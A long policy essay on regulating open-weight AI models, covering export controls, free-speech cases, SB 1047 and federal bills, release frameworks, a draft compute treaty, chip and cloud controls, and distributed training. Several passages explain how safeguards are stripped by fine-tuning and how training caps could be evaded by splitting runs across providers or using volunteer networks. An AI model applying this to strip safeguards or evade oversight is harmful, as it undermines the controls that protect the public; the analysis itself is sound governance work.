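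Reddie links the lenient treatment of open weights to the impossibility of taking them back. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right "chokepoints". Advanced chips are an obvious candidate.

An essay in Just Security points out that removing the exclusion would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wanted a model, which would destroy "the core of open access". It adds that such controls would do little about misuse inside the United States. This objection also applies to the Anthropic order, which addressed a possible cyber threat by restricting only foreigners.

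### The 2025 control on closed weights

The department had already written one export control specifically for AI models. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, it added Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091 to the government's list of controlled items. This category covered the weights of closed models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and exporters would have needed a licence to send them to any country.

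King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* (2025) explains that the rule expressly left out open-weight models, even those above the threshold. Nobody knew of an open-weight model that large at the time.

The rule also excluded any closed model less powerful than the best open-weight one. If a company had published a very capable model, American companies would have been free to export the weights of their weaker closed models, so a foreign developer could have loosened the American control without consulting the US government.

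| | ECCN 4E091, January 2025 | Anthropic order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All closed models above 10²⁶ operations, unless weaker than the best open-weight model | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| Activity restricted | Transferring the weights | Giving foreign nationals access to the models |
| Foreign customers who only send prompts | Not covered | Covered |
| Foreign employees | Exempt if they were permanent employees of companies from approved countries | Covered until 30 June for Fable 5; for Mythos 5, those at Anthropic and the listed organisations were exempt from 26 June |
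| Allied countries | Exception for 18 countries and territories, subject to security conditions | No exception |
| Published weights | Expressly excluded | Not mentioned, but outside the regulations |
| How it ended | The Trump administration announced its repeal in May 2025 | The department withdrew it after 18 days |

Grok 4 was above the threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, so its weights could have fallen under the 2025 rule. xAI might have needed a licence to copy them to a data centre in Brazil, but not to answer a Brazilian customer from a computer in Tennessee. The June order was therefore much harsher than the 2025 rule on a company that sells access, even though it covered only two models.

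The repeal came two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule. The rule's exact legal status is unclear. According to Harvard Law Review, the bureau rescinded it, while Reddie describes the licence requirement as "currently not enforced". If the rule remains in the regulations, a later administration could start enforcing it more quickly than it could write a new one.

### How the government could narrow the exclusion

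The exclusion for published material is part of a regulation, so the Commerce Department can change it without a vote in Congress. Harvard Law Review notes that a law the government uses for sanctions prohibits controls on "informational materials". The export regulations rest on a different statute, which doesn't have that limit.

The government has narrowed the exclusion before. In 1996 it moved civilian encryption software from the State Department's arms rules to the Commerce Department's export rules, but didn't apply the usual exclusion for published software. A programmer needed a licence to post encryption source code online, although anyone could send the same code abroad in a printed book. In January 2000 the Commerce Department began letting people post such code without a licence if they notified the government.

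A more recent exception concerns 3D-printed guns. Since 2020, certain files that a machine can use to make a gun have remained under export control even after someone posts them online. The department could write a similar exception for the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of compute. An American company or volunteer group would then need a licence before publishing those weights.

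Such a rule would work best on models that nobody had published yet. It could also require American websites to take down older ones, but it couldn't remove copies already downloaded around the world. Developers who expected the rule might rush to publish before it took effect, which would give the department a reason to act without warning, as it did with Anthropic.

A developer that had already received an order would be in a riskier position. It could post the weights and argue that the exclusion applied from that moment. But the government could answer that posting them was an export without a licence, and the developer would risk criminal penalties by testing the question. Few volunteers would want to take that risk, and a company would also be giving away its product.

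### Source code and free speech

If the government did require licences for publication, developers would probably challenge the rule under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The best precedents come from the encryption rules of the 1990s.

Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to publish its source code and discuss it with other researchers. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that programmers use source code to explain their ideas to each other, much as mathematicians use equations.

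The panel treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that stops people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. American courts rarely accept prior restraints. But the court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case with more judges, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing. Lawyers still cite the panel's reasoning, but it doesn't bind any court.

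*Junger v. Daley* (2000) is a safer precedent, although it gives developers less protection. Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. Another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But because code also makes computers do things, the court said the government could restrict it if the harm was real and the restriction would directly reduce that harm. It sent the case back to the lower court without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test.

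Under the *Junger* test, the government would find it hard to defend a licence requirement for an American open-weight model if foreigners could already download an equally dangerous Chinese model, because the restriction would do little to reduce the harm. The government would have a better case for restricting a model well ahead of everything else available, which is also the model that open developers would most want to share.

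### Are weights speech?

Neither case was about weights, and the *Bernstein* panel limited its decision to source code. It left open whether the First Amendment protects object code, which people can't easily read. Weights are even harder to read. A person can learn a method from a page of source code, but almost nothing from a page of a model's billions of numbers.

Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that humans use source code to express ideas to each other, while weights mainly serve as instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) similarly concludes in its discussion of licensing that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

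An essay in Lawfare takes the opposite view, arguing that language models deserve special protection because they are models of human expression, which the law calls "pure speech". Courts would then apply strict scrutiny, their most demanding test, which requires the government to show that a restriction serves a compelling interest and is the least restrictive way to do so.

The essay's argument is stronger for the text that a model writes than for the weights. Training a model on other people's speech doesn't make the weights a message from the developer. Open developers have a better argument when they publish weights so that other researchers can study how a model works, because the weights are then part of a scientific exchange. For this reason, a court might protect a university that shares an experimental model but be less sympathetic to a company that publishes a finished product.

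OpenCog publishes code that people write and read, so *Junger* fairly directly supports its right to publish. A group that publishes a paper and its training code would also have a strong case. But a volunteer who fine-tunes GLM-5.3 and posts only the new weights would have to convince a court that weights deserve the same protection, which courts haven't settled. If the government restricted weights but not code, researchers could still publish their methods, but only developers with enough computing power could use them to build a frontier model.

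### When the government can stop publication

A court may block even clearly protected speech if the danger is great enough. In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), the government sued a magazine that planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had pieced the design together from public sources and interviews. The judge doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but he thought it might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, so he ordered the magazine not to publish it.

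The Atomic Energy Act gave the government strong support, since it treats nuclear weapon design information as secret even if a private citizen works it out alone. No comparable statute covers the weights or methods of advanced AI, although *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* notes that policymakers have proposed classifying some AI research. Such a law could apply to a lone researcher who had never worked for the government.

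The injunction lasted only about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper published similar information from another source, and the government dropped its case before an appeals court could rule. *The Progressive* supports the idea that a judge may block an extremely dangerous publication, but it is only one trial court's decision. It also shows that an injunction quickly becomes pointless when other people have the same information. Model weights spread even more easily than a magazine article, though reproducing them from scratch is far more expensive.

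In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) argues that legislators should include First Amendment protections in any system for licensing weights, without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. He considers the answer unclear. A licensing law with these protections would be more likely to survive if courts later decided that weights are speech.

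The Supreme Court described the basic protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship. Officials must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, they must go to court and prove that the law allows it, and the court must rule promptly. The *Bernstein* panel found the encryption rules unconstitutional partly because they lacked such limits.

The Anthropic order had none of these protections. Lutnick set no deadline, gave Anthropic no criteria for lifting the order and didn't need a judge's approval. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models, but wants the law to set out a process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

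Courts may require less of the government if weights aren't speech. Regulators could then license models the way they approve aircraft or drugs, two of the templates that *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* considers. A manufacturer has to prove that a drug is safe and effective before selling it. Film is speech, so a censor who wants to block a film has to prove that it is unlawful.

This difference could determine whether volunteers publish at all. A company can pay for months of safety tests and, if the regulator refuses approval, a lawsuit. A volunteer project usually can't afford either, so it would benefit most from a short deadline for the regulator and a rule that makes the government go to court before blocking a release. But a short deadline would give officials less time to test a model whose release they could never reverse.

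## Duties that an open release cannot meet

A law can prevent open releases without mentioning them. Suppose it requires every developer of an advanced model to be able to shut the model down. A company that only sells access can comply by switching off its servers, but one that has published the weights cannot shut down the copies running on other people's computers.

In August 2024, California legislators passed SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. The bill included a shutdown duty and combined most of the duties that legislators have since considered for frontier models. The governor vetoed it a month later, but its text is a useful guide to which duties an open developer can perform.

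### What a developer loses by publishing

A company with a closed model can train it to refuse dangerous requests, screen prompts and answers with separate software, and close the accounts of people who misuse it. If the company publishes the weights, it can't cut off anyone's access. It can publish the screening software too, but anyone running the model can turn that off, and they can undo the safety training by fine-tuning the model.

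Tse and colleagues point out that fine-tuning can also defeat the safeguards of a closed model, if the company offers fine-tuning as a service. But a company that notices a customer doing this can cut off their access.

Most users can't remove the safeguards from an open-weight model themselves, but they can download a version from which one skilled group has already removed them. The largest models need expensive hardware, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse at the frontier to come mainly from groups with money and expertise.

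Corrections to an open model spread less reliably than the model itself. Anthropic could give every Fable 5 user its new classifier at once, but the developer of an open model can only publish a repaired version. Users have to choose to install it, and someone who wants to exploit the flaw will keep the old one.

### Nine duties and three developers

The table compares a closed company, a company that publishes its weights, and a volunteer project that shares every version during development. It assumes that their models are equally capable and that a law imposes all nine duties on all three developers.

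| Duty | Closed company | Company publishing weights | Volunteer project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Yes | Yes, but must also test altered versions | Only if it keeps each version private until the tests end |
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay for an outside audit | Yes | Yes | Rarely |
| Secure the weights | Yes | Until release | No |
| Monitor users | Yes | Only on its own service | No |
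| Report incidents | Yes | Those it hears about | Those it hears about |
| Correct or recall the model | Yes | Can correct it but not recall it | Can correct it but not recall it |
| Shut the model down | Yes | Only its own copies | Only its own copies |
| Pay damages | Usually | Usually | Rarely |

Testing is harder for open developers because they have to consider how other people could alter the model, while a closed company can test its product with all the safeguards on. Tse and colleagues recommend that open-weight developers first alter a private copy to estimate the worst that a well-funded group could do with it. OpenAI researchers ran tests of this kind in August 2025 and compared the altered models with other open and closed ones. It is too late for a volunteer project to do this with a version it has already shared.

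The FRONTIER Act would partly solve that problem. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, giving a model to a third party mainly to develop or evaluate it doesn't count as deployment. A project could therefore share unfinished versions with its contributors, but a public download page would be harder to defend.

Any of the three developers can publish a safety plan, but following it may be harder. SB 1047 required a developer to make senior staff responsible for ensuring that employees and contractors followed it. A volunteer project could give an experienced member this role, but that person would have little authority over contributors who can leave at any time.

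In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want outside auditors not only to test models but also to see confidential records on training, computing and management, and to interview staff. They count a model as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, which would include the leading open-weight models. A public project can easily give an auditor its weights and code. But the audit would also judge the organisation, and a loose group of volunteers may have no staff or management records.

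Brundage and colleagues also warn that changes to a system can make an audit misleading within days or weeks. A company with a closed model can let an auditor monitor its live service for such changes, but an auditor of an open model can vouch only for the version the developer published.

The duty to secure the weights ends when a developer publishes them, but SB 1047 required developers to have protection against highly skilled and well-funded attackers in place before training started. A project that develops its model in public would have to start working in private, or argue that no access is unauthorised when anyone may download the files.

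Only those who run a model can monitor how people use it, so legislators could assign that duty to them instead of to whoever trained it. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which two House members announced in September 2026, takes roughly this approach. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write guidelines for organisations on tracking AI agents and monitoring their actions.

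All three developers can report incidents, but a closed company will learn of more. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident after learning of it. Its definition of an incident included malicious use of a model's weights that clearly increased the risk of catastrophic harm, so the developer of a popular open model might have had to report misuse by strangers.

A company that keeps its weights private can also replace a faulty model overnight. A company that publishes weights can take down its own download link and ask sites such as Hugging Face to do the same, but it can't delete copies that people have already downloaded.

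Open developers can meet a shutdown duty if it covers only the copies they run. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July 2026, has this limit. According to Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the bill would apply to companies that earn at least $500 million a year from offering a model through a hosted service or programming interface. They would have to be able to block accounts, disable particular abilities or shut the model down. Personal, academic and non-commercial uses would be exempt. If a covered company had also published the weights, downloaded copies would keep running after the shutdown.

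Damages are also harder for open developers to cover. A closed company can raise its prices to pay for insurance, but a company that publishes weights earns nothing from most of the people who run its model, even though it could owe damages for what they do. An informal group of volunteers usually has no assets, so victims might sue its organisers personally.

SB 1047 allowed penalties in addition to damages. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, a developer could owe up to 10% of the cost of training the model, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a $140 million training run, the maximum penalties would be $14 million and $42 million. The bill calculated training cost from the market price of computing, so a project that trained on donated chips would have faced the same penalty as a company that paid for them.

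### How California narrowed the shutdown duty

SB 1047 would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of over $100 million. Like the later laws, it would have affected volunteer projects mainly through the companies whose weights they build on.

Early versions of the California bill required a developer to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping the model and all its copies and derivatives on every computer in the possession of "a person". Read literally, that could include a stranger's computer. On 5 June 2024 the California Legislature limited the definition to computers that the developer or the operator of a large computing cluster possessed or controlled. It also excluded models that people had received under a licence granted automatically and without negotiation, as open licences are.

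The simpler final text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as stopping the training, the model "controlled by a developer", and any derivatives the developer controlled. The unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that developers had no duty to shut down open-weight copies outside their control, and the text supports this reading. The bill still required operators of large clusters to be able to shut down the computers that certain customers used to train or run models. An open model running on rented chips could therefore have gone offline even though its developer did not control it.

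Another change was less helpful to open developers. In the June version, a developer could avoid most of the bill's duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that a model wouldn't have hazardous abilities even after others modified it. A committee of the California State Assembly proposed removing this exemption, and the final bill had nothing like it.

The amendments also didn't resolve the main objection of critics such as Andrew Ng, that a developer shouldn't be responsible for what other people do with a model. Before releasing a model, the developer had to take reasonable care to prevent it and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on critical infrastructure that does at least $500 million in damage. The bill also prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" of such harm. Unlike the shutdown duty,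 these rules covered derivatives that the developer didn't control.

The bill was unclear about which derivatives counted. It listed fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, so a literal reading left out the cheap fine-tuning that most people do. But the summary describes a derivative as any copy or modified version, and developers had to test for the effects of later modifications either way. A cautious company would have assumed that cheap modifications counted.

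Supporters could answer that reasonable care doesn't mean perfect safety, and that people already owe it under ordinary negligence law. The bill excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. The summary suggests that judges would often ask whether an attacker could have done the same damage without the developer's model. Under that test, the publisher of a weak or widely copied model would have faced little risk of liability.

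A company with an unusually capable model had more reason to worry. If only the model's safeguards kept the risk reasonable, and anyone could remove them cheaply, a court might decide that publishing the weights was unreasonable but selling access to the same model was not. The release rule could then have effectively banned publishing the strongest models. The bill was meant to prevent dangerous releases, so whether this was a flaw depends on how dangerous those models are.

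Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024 over concerns about which models it covered, according to Foley & Lardner (2024). Exactly a year later, he signed SB 53, which has no shutdown requirement. Companies that publish weights can meet its reporting duties.

### Testing as a condition of release

On the day that Newsom signed SB 53, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter federal bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. It would require developers of systems trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, to hand over the code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy such a system without meeting these duties.

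Publishing weights would count as deployment, because the bill's definition expressly includes open-source releases. The definition also covers any other way of giving people access to a system outside the developer's custody, so it would still apply if a developer argued that a model with secret training data isn't truly open source.

The bill is weaker than a licensing law because a developer has to take part in the tests but doesn't have to pass them. The department would write a report on the risks, and the developer could publish the weights regardless of the report's findings. However, the bill sets no deadline for the tests and doesn't specify whether a developer may release a model during testing.

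A volunteer project might be able to comply. The definition of a developer includes anyone who takes steps to start a training run, so a project could join the programme at the beginning. If taking part is enough, it could then share each new version as long as it kept cooperating. The department would do the testing itself, and the bill mentions no fee.

Individuals who modify models would be in a worse position. The bill's definition of a developer also includes anyone who "owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a large enough open model might therefore have to join the programme before posting the result. The fine for violations is at least $1 million per day, with no lower amount for individuals or small organisations.

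Stricter rules could follow, because the Secretary of Energy would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, including licensing requirements, within 360 days of enactment. A separate Senate draft would go further and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). An official deciding whether to allow an open release would also have to consider every later modification, and might approve a closed version of the same model much sooner.

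In September 2026, Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders for a vote on their bill, arguing that industry-led tests weren't enough. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that House Speaker Mike Johnson and President Trump resisted quick action on AI. If the bill doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

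### Safeguards that might survive publication

If a developer can't control a model after release, regulators can ask for more beforehand. Özcan and colleagues report that, because open-weight developers can hardly monitor misuse, the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models already encourages them to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to people who will build on the model.

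A developer can release a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3 in August 2026. Z.AI let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then widened access through a hosted service, and published the weights last. Until that final step, it could still have withdrawn the model. The staged release may have given defenders some warning, but the published model could still produce the attacks on Firefox that Epoch AI later reported.

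A developer can also stop a model from learning dangerous material by removing it from the training data. Tse and colleagues consider this one of the most durable defences. Three 2025 studies they cite, including O'Brien and colleagues' *Deep Ignorance*, found that models trained on filtered data resisted later attempts to add the dangerous knowledge far better than models given safeguards after training. The filtering didn't reduce performance on unrelated tasks.

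Filtering the training data can't stop a user from giving the model dangerous documents and asking for help with them. Researchers also don't know exactly which training texts lead to which abilities. Hacking skills may be particularly hard to filter out, because finding and fixing bugs takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting them.

Tamper-resistant training has less encouraging results. Researchers try to build safeguards so deeply into a model that removing them would take almost as much work as training it again. One approach, unlearning, aims to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, but Tse and colleagues report that it tends to hide the knowledge instead, and that others have broken leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples. A newer method puts selected abilities into separate modules that the developer can leave out of the published version, but researchers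 have shown this only at small scale.

Even the tests of these safeguards can be misleading, because a safeguard may withstand the attacks its inventors tried but fail against one they didn't try. Developers don't yet have good evidence to support a promise to a regulator that published safeguards will last.

### The November 2026 framework

In November 2026, Tse and colleagues at Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, worked with Z.AI to produce a framework for open releases. They started from a general framework for frontier AI and replaced the steps that depend on control after release with measures that don't.

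Under the framework, a developer considers four factors together:

- where and how people will use the model;
- who might misuse it;
- what abilities someone could get out of it with enough effort;
- how well society could withstand the harm.

The danger threshold should be at a lower level of ability for an open model than for a closed one, because more people can modify an open model and nobody supervises its use. The developer then puts the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights as long as modified versions would also be acceptably safe. It should restrict or stage the release in the yellow zone and suspend it in the red zone.

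The developer should also compare the model with the tools people can already get. A model that adds little to them needs only light checks, so most community projects would avoid heavier testing. A model that goes beyond the best closed models should get the most intensive testing and an outside audit.

The framework is more useful as a procedure than as a legal standard. Developers weigh the four factors by judgement, so two developers could put the same model in different zones. The framework is voluntary, and Z.AI has a commercial interest in rules that let it keep publishing. A regulator could still adopt parts of it, for example by requiring tests on altered copies instead of a shutdown switch that wouldn't work.

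Some duties would shift to the sites that host models, which could check who downloads the riskiest ones, and to the companies that run them, which could monitor their own users. But the framework does not settle who is responsible when someone modifies a published model and causes harm. The same problem made SB 1047 hard for open developers to accept.

### The same audit fee for a large company and a small project

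Even if an open developer can perform a duty, it may not be able to pay for it. Suppose an annual audit costs $1 million. A company with $2 billion in revenue would pay 0.05% of it, or one dollar in every 2,000. A project with a budget of $2 million would pay half of everything it has. For the company to feel the same burden, its audit would have to cost $1 billion. (These figures are invented, but any fixed fee has the same effect.)

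Laws with size thresholds, such as the FRONTIER Act, avoid much of this problem. SB 1047 had no revenue test, so its audit duty applied to every developer of a covered model. A developer that had paid $100 million for computing could easily find another $1 million for an audit, but a project that trained on donated chips could have been covered with only $2 million in the bank.

Donors or a government could pay the audit fee, or several projects could share an auditor. These arrangements would help less if each new version needed its own audit. At $1 million per audit, a project with a $2 million budget would owe $12 million a year if it published 12 versions. It could publish once a year instead, but its contributors would then have to do most of their work in private.

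## How a ban could be enforced against open projects

If a government banned large training runs, it could enforce the ban against a company by inspecting its offices, freezing its bank accounts or charging its executives. A volunteer project may have none of these. The government would then have to act against whoever makes the project's chips, runs its data centres, hosts its weights, runs its models for other people or writes its code.

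Some open projects are already large enough for a strict ban to cover. In September 2026, Marin, which publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it works, began its largest training run on computing power that the Jen-Hsun and Lori Huang Foundation gave it, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). The model has 23 billion active parameters and will learn from 18 trillion tokens. At the standard estimate of six FLOP per active parameter per token, training will take about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is a fortieth of the threshold in the American laws, but two and a half times the limit in a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of superintelligence.

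### The draft treaty

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until it is safe, which could take decades. They concede that the political will for this doesn't exist. An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), also borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons.

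| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing at the site; developers may use only listed techniques |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model older than the treaty, with more than 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Owning a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Allowed only in a declared and monitored facility |

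Sixteen Nvidia H100 AI chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP, so few hobbyists would cross that threshold by accident.

The treaty would treat anyone who breaks the training limits without authorisation as trying to build superintelligence, even if they only want to build a better translation model. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. But Marin is training a general-purpose model, so it would have to stop or persuade that body to exempt it.

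### Chip makers and sellers

Governments can watch chip makers most easily because there are so few. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the advanced processors in them, and only the Dutch company ASML builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the treaty, inspectors would track each new chip from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory that couldn't be monitored would have to stop making AI chips, and sellers would rarely get permission to supply a country outside the treaty.

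Chips that people already own are harder to track. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) puts the world's stock at about 15.7 million H100-equivalents. The treaty would give each country 120 days to find every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it to a declared site. Countries would search using sales records, electricity data and informants, but some owners would hide their chips.

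Others would smuggle chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips in about seven months before the US Justice Department broke it up. At the treaty's price of roughly $31,000 each, that would be about 5,000 chips. In a single data centre, they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than three days.

Chip makers can also check where their products are after selling them. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Nvidia announced it would require some overseas cloud providers to verify the location of its chips. This could reveal that a chip has moved to another country, but not what it is computing.

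### Data centres and their customers

A project that owns no chips has to borrow or rent them. A government could therefore require cloud companies to identify their customers, as banks do under "know your customer" rules. To enforce a cap on training computation, a cloud company would check who owns and controls the customer, estimate how much computation each job uses, and stop any job that exceeds the cap.

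Under the treaty, inspectors would also monitor the data centres directly. They could install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, and rerun some jobs to check that the operator had described them honestly. They could also make the operator connect its chips with slower cables, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a finished model does.

A project could try to hide a large training run by dividing it among several cloud companies under different names. Each company would see a small, legal job, and only an authority with records from all of them could calculate the total. The project could also use a provider in a country that hadn't joined the ban.

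### The November 2026 rule on rented chips

The US government already makes some suppliers check who will use a data centre. Its export controls kept Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many rented the same chips in Malaysia, Singapore and other nearby countries. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security released an interim rule to stop these rentals.

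Under the rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know it will provide a company based in China, Russia or another restricted country with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites an estimate that this equals about 750 H100s. The rule also covers these companies' subsidiaries.

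According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the bureau expects suppliers to keep records of how the data centre checks its customers and their owners. If the data centre won't provide this information, the bureau presumes that the supplier knows of a forbidden use, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days from the rule's effective date to get a licence. National Law Review expected that date to be 19 November.

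The rule applies based on where a customer is based, whether or not it publishes its models. An American volunteer group could rent 1,000 H100s from a data centre in Japan without triggering the rule, but the data centre would need a licence to rent them to Moonshot, the Chinese company that publishes the Kimi models. An international network with no headquarters might fall outside the rule, unless it was training a model for a company from a restricted country. The network would still be worse off if Chinese companies had fewer chips and therefore published weaker models.

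A company could also train a large model with slightly fewer chips than the limit. At the speed Scher and colleagues assume, 750 H100s would take about five months to match the computation used for DeepSeek V4-Pro, though they would need more than four years to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Renting from several data centres wouldn't necessarily get around the limit, because the rule adds together the chips at "linked" sites that share work. But if a customer linked the sites itself, each operator might see only its own part of the work.

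The rule may not survive a legal challenge, because the bureau used to treat cloud computing as a service outside its regulations. It also supported a bill to give it power over remote access, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). The bureau now claims that a 2023 rule prohibited such rentals all along, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

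The new rule also formally removes the 2025 control on the weights of large closed models. A later administration that wanted to restore this control would have to write a new rule.

### How to train a model over the internet

Controls on data centres work only if developers need data centres. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large data centres are attractive to regulators because they are easy to detect and belong to a few companies. Volunteers could avoid using large data centres by connecting many smaller computers over the internet.

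Training a large model over home internet connections is difficult because the chips have to exchange so much data. During ordinary training, each chip works on a different part of the training data and calculates how the weights should change, and the chips then combine their results before they continue. They do this many times, over very fast cables. A home connection might upload 60 megabits per second. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek V3 this way over such connections would take about 5,000 years.

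Researchers have found several ways to reduce the traffic:

- Each computer trains alone for a while and shares only the total change in its weights. In one method, DiLoCo, computers can take up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in quality.
- Computers send only the largest changes and round them to fewer digits. They save what they left out and add it to a later message.
- Each computer holds only some of the model's layers and passes its results to the next one. Home graphics cards, which have little memory, can then help train a model too large for any of them.

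Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) combined the first two methods in *Covenant-72B*. Their computers exchanged data once every 30 steps and sent only the 64 largest changes from each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 bits for its position. This compression reduced each block from 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits to 64 × 14 = 896, a factor of 146. Together, the two methods reduced the data sent by a factor of about 4,400 compared with sharing every change in full at every step.

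These savings make training less efficient. Epoch AI reports that in one set of experiments, spreading DiLoCo training over eight groups of machines instead of one had the same effect as losing a third of the computing power. If that pattern continued, a network of 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computation as a single data centre to train an equally good model.

### The largest distributed runs

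The table compares four distributed training runs with Grok 4, which took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. The training compute figures come from the 6ND formula.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Grok 4 took | Who could take part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10²² | 19,000 times more | Anyone; mostly home graphics cards |
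| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10²² | 8,300 times more | Approved participants |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 1,700 times more | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 1,100 times more | Anyone with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips |

Lidin and colleagues call Covenant-72B the largest run of its kind. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored slightly lower, at 65.6%. That model was trained on almost twice as many tokens but dates from 2023. 0G Labs (2026), a blockchain company, claims to have trained a larger model, with 107 billion parameters, in July 2025. In March 2026 it began training the model again in public and promised to release the weights, which would let outsiders check the result.

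Pluralis-8B is much smaller but closer to what volunteers could do at home. According to *Agora* (2026), a paper from the company Pluralis Research, 330 computers took part over 40 days, and their owners could join or leave at any time. The network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s in a data centre.

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the compute used in the largest distributed training runs was growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for frontier models. At those rates distributed runs would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch doubts that the networks can find enough chips to do so this decade. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. A network that fast could do about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, roughly the amount used to train GPT-4.

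That would be far behind the frontier but 20 times the draft treaty's cap, which the network would pass in its first five days.

### Acting against a distributed network

The treaty would count any chips that people connect to work on the same job as a single cluster, including those in a distributed network. Pluralis-8B's reported speed and efficiency imply that its network had about as much computing power as 41 H100s, so it would have exceeded the 16-chip limit, even though no participant needed more than a home computer. The owners would have had to disconnect their graphics cards or move them to a monitored facility.

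Covenant-72B would have been easier to stop. Each participant used eight B200s, which are about as powerful as 18 H100s, so each would have exceeded the limit alone. Few people own such machines, and a government could look for them through sellers and cloud companies.

Even a network that anyone can join may depend on a few companies. Covenant's participants uploaded their results to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and everyone on the network could see where those accounts were. An investigator could have joined, listed the accounts and ordered Cloudflare to close them. The network also relied on a validator, a program that tested each contribution and chose which ones to use. If the authorities had shut down the validator, the participants would have needed another way to keep out useless or malicious contributions.

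A group could avoid these weaknesses by sending data directly between members and admitting only people it trusts. But a closed network would attract fewer volunteers and so have less computing power. Even so, the authorities would have to identify hundreds of households whose electricity and internet use might look ordinary. It is also unclear whether any of those households is legally the model's developer, as the earlier section on thresholds explains, so a ban would need to forbid taking part in such a network as well as organising one.

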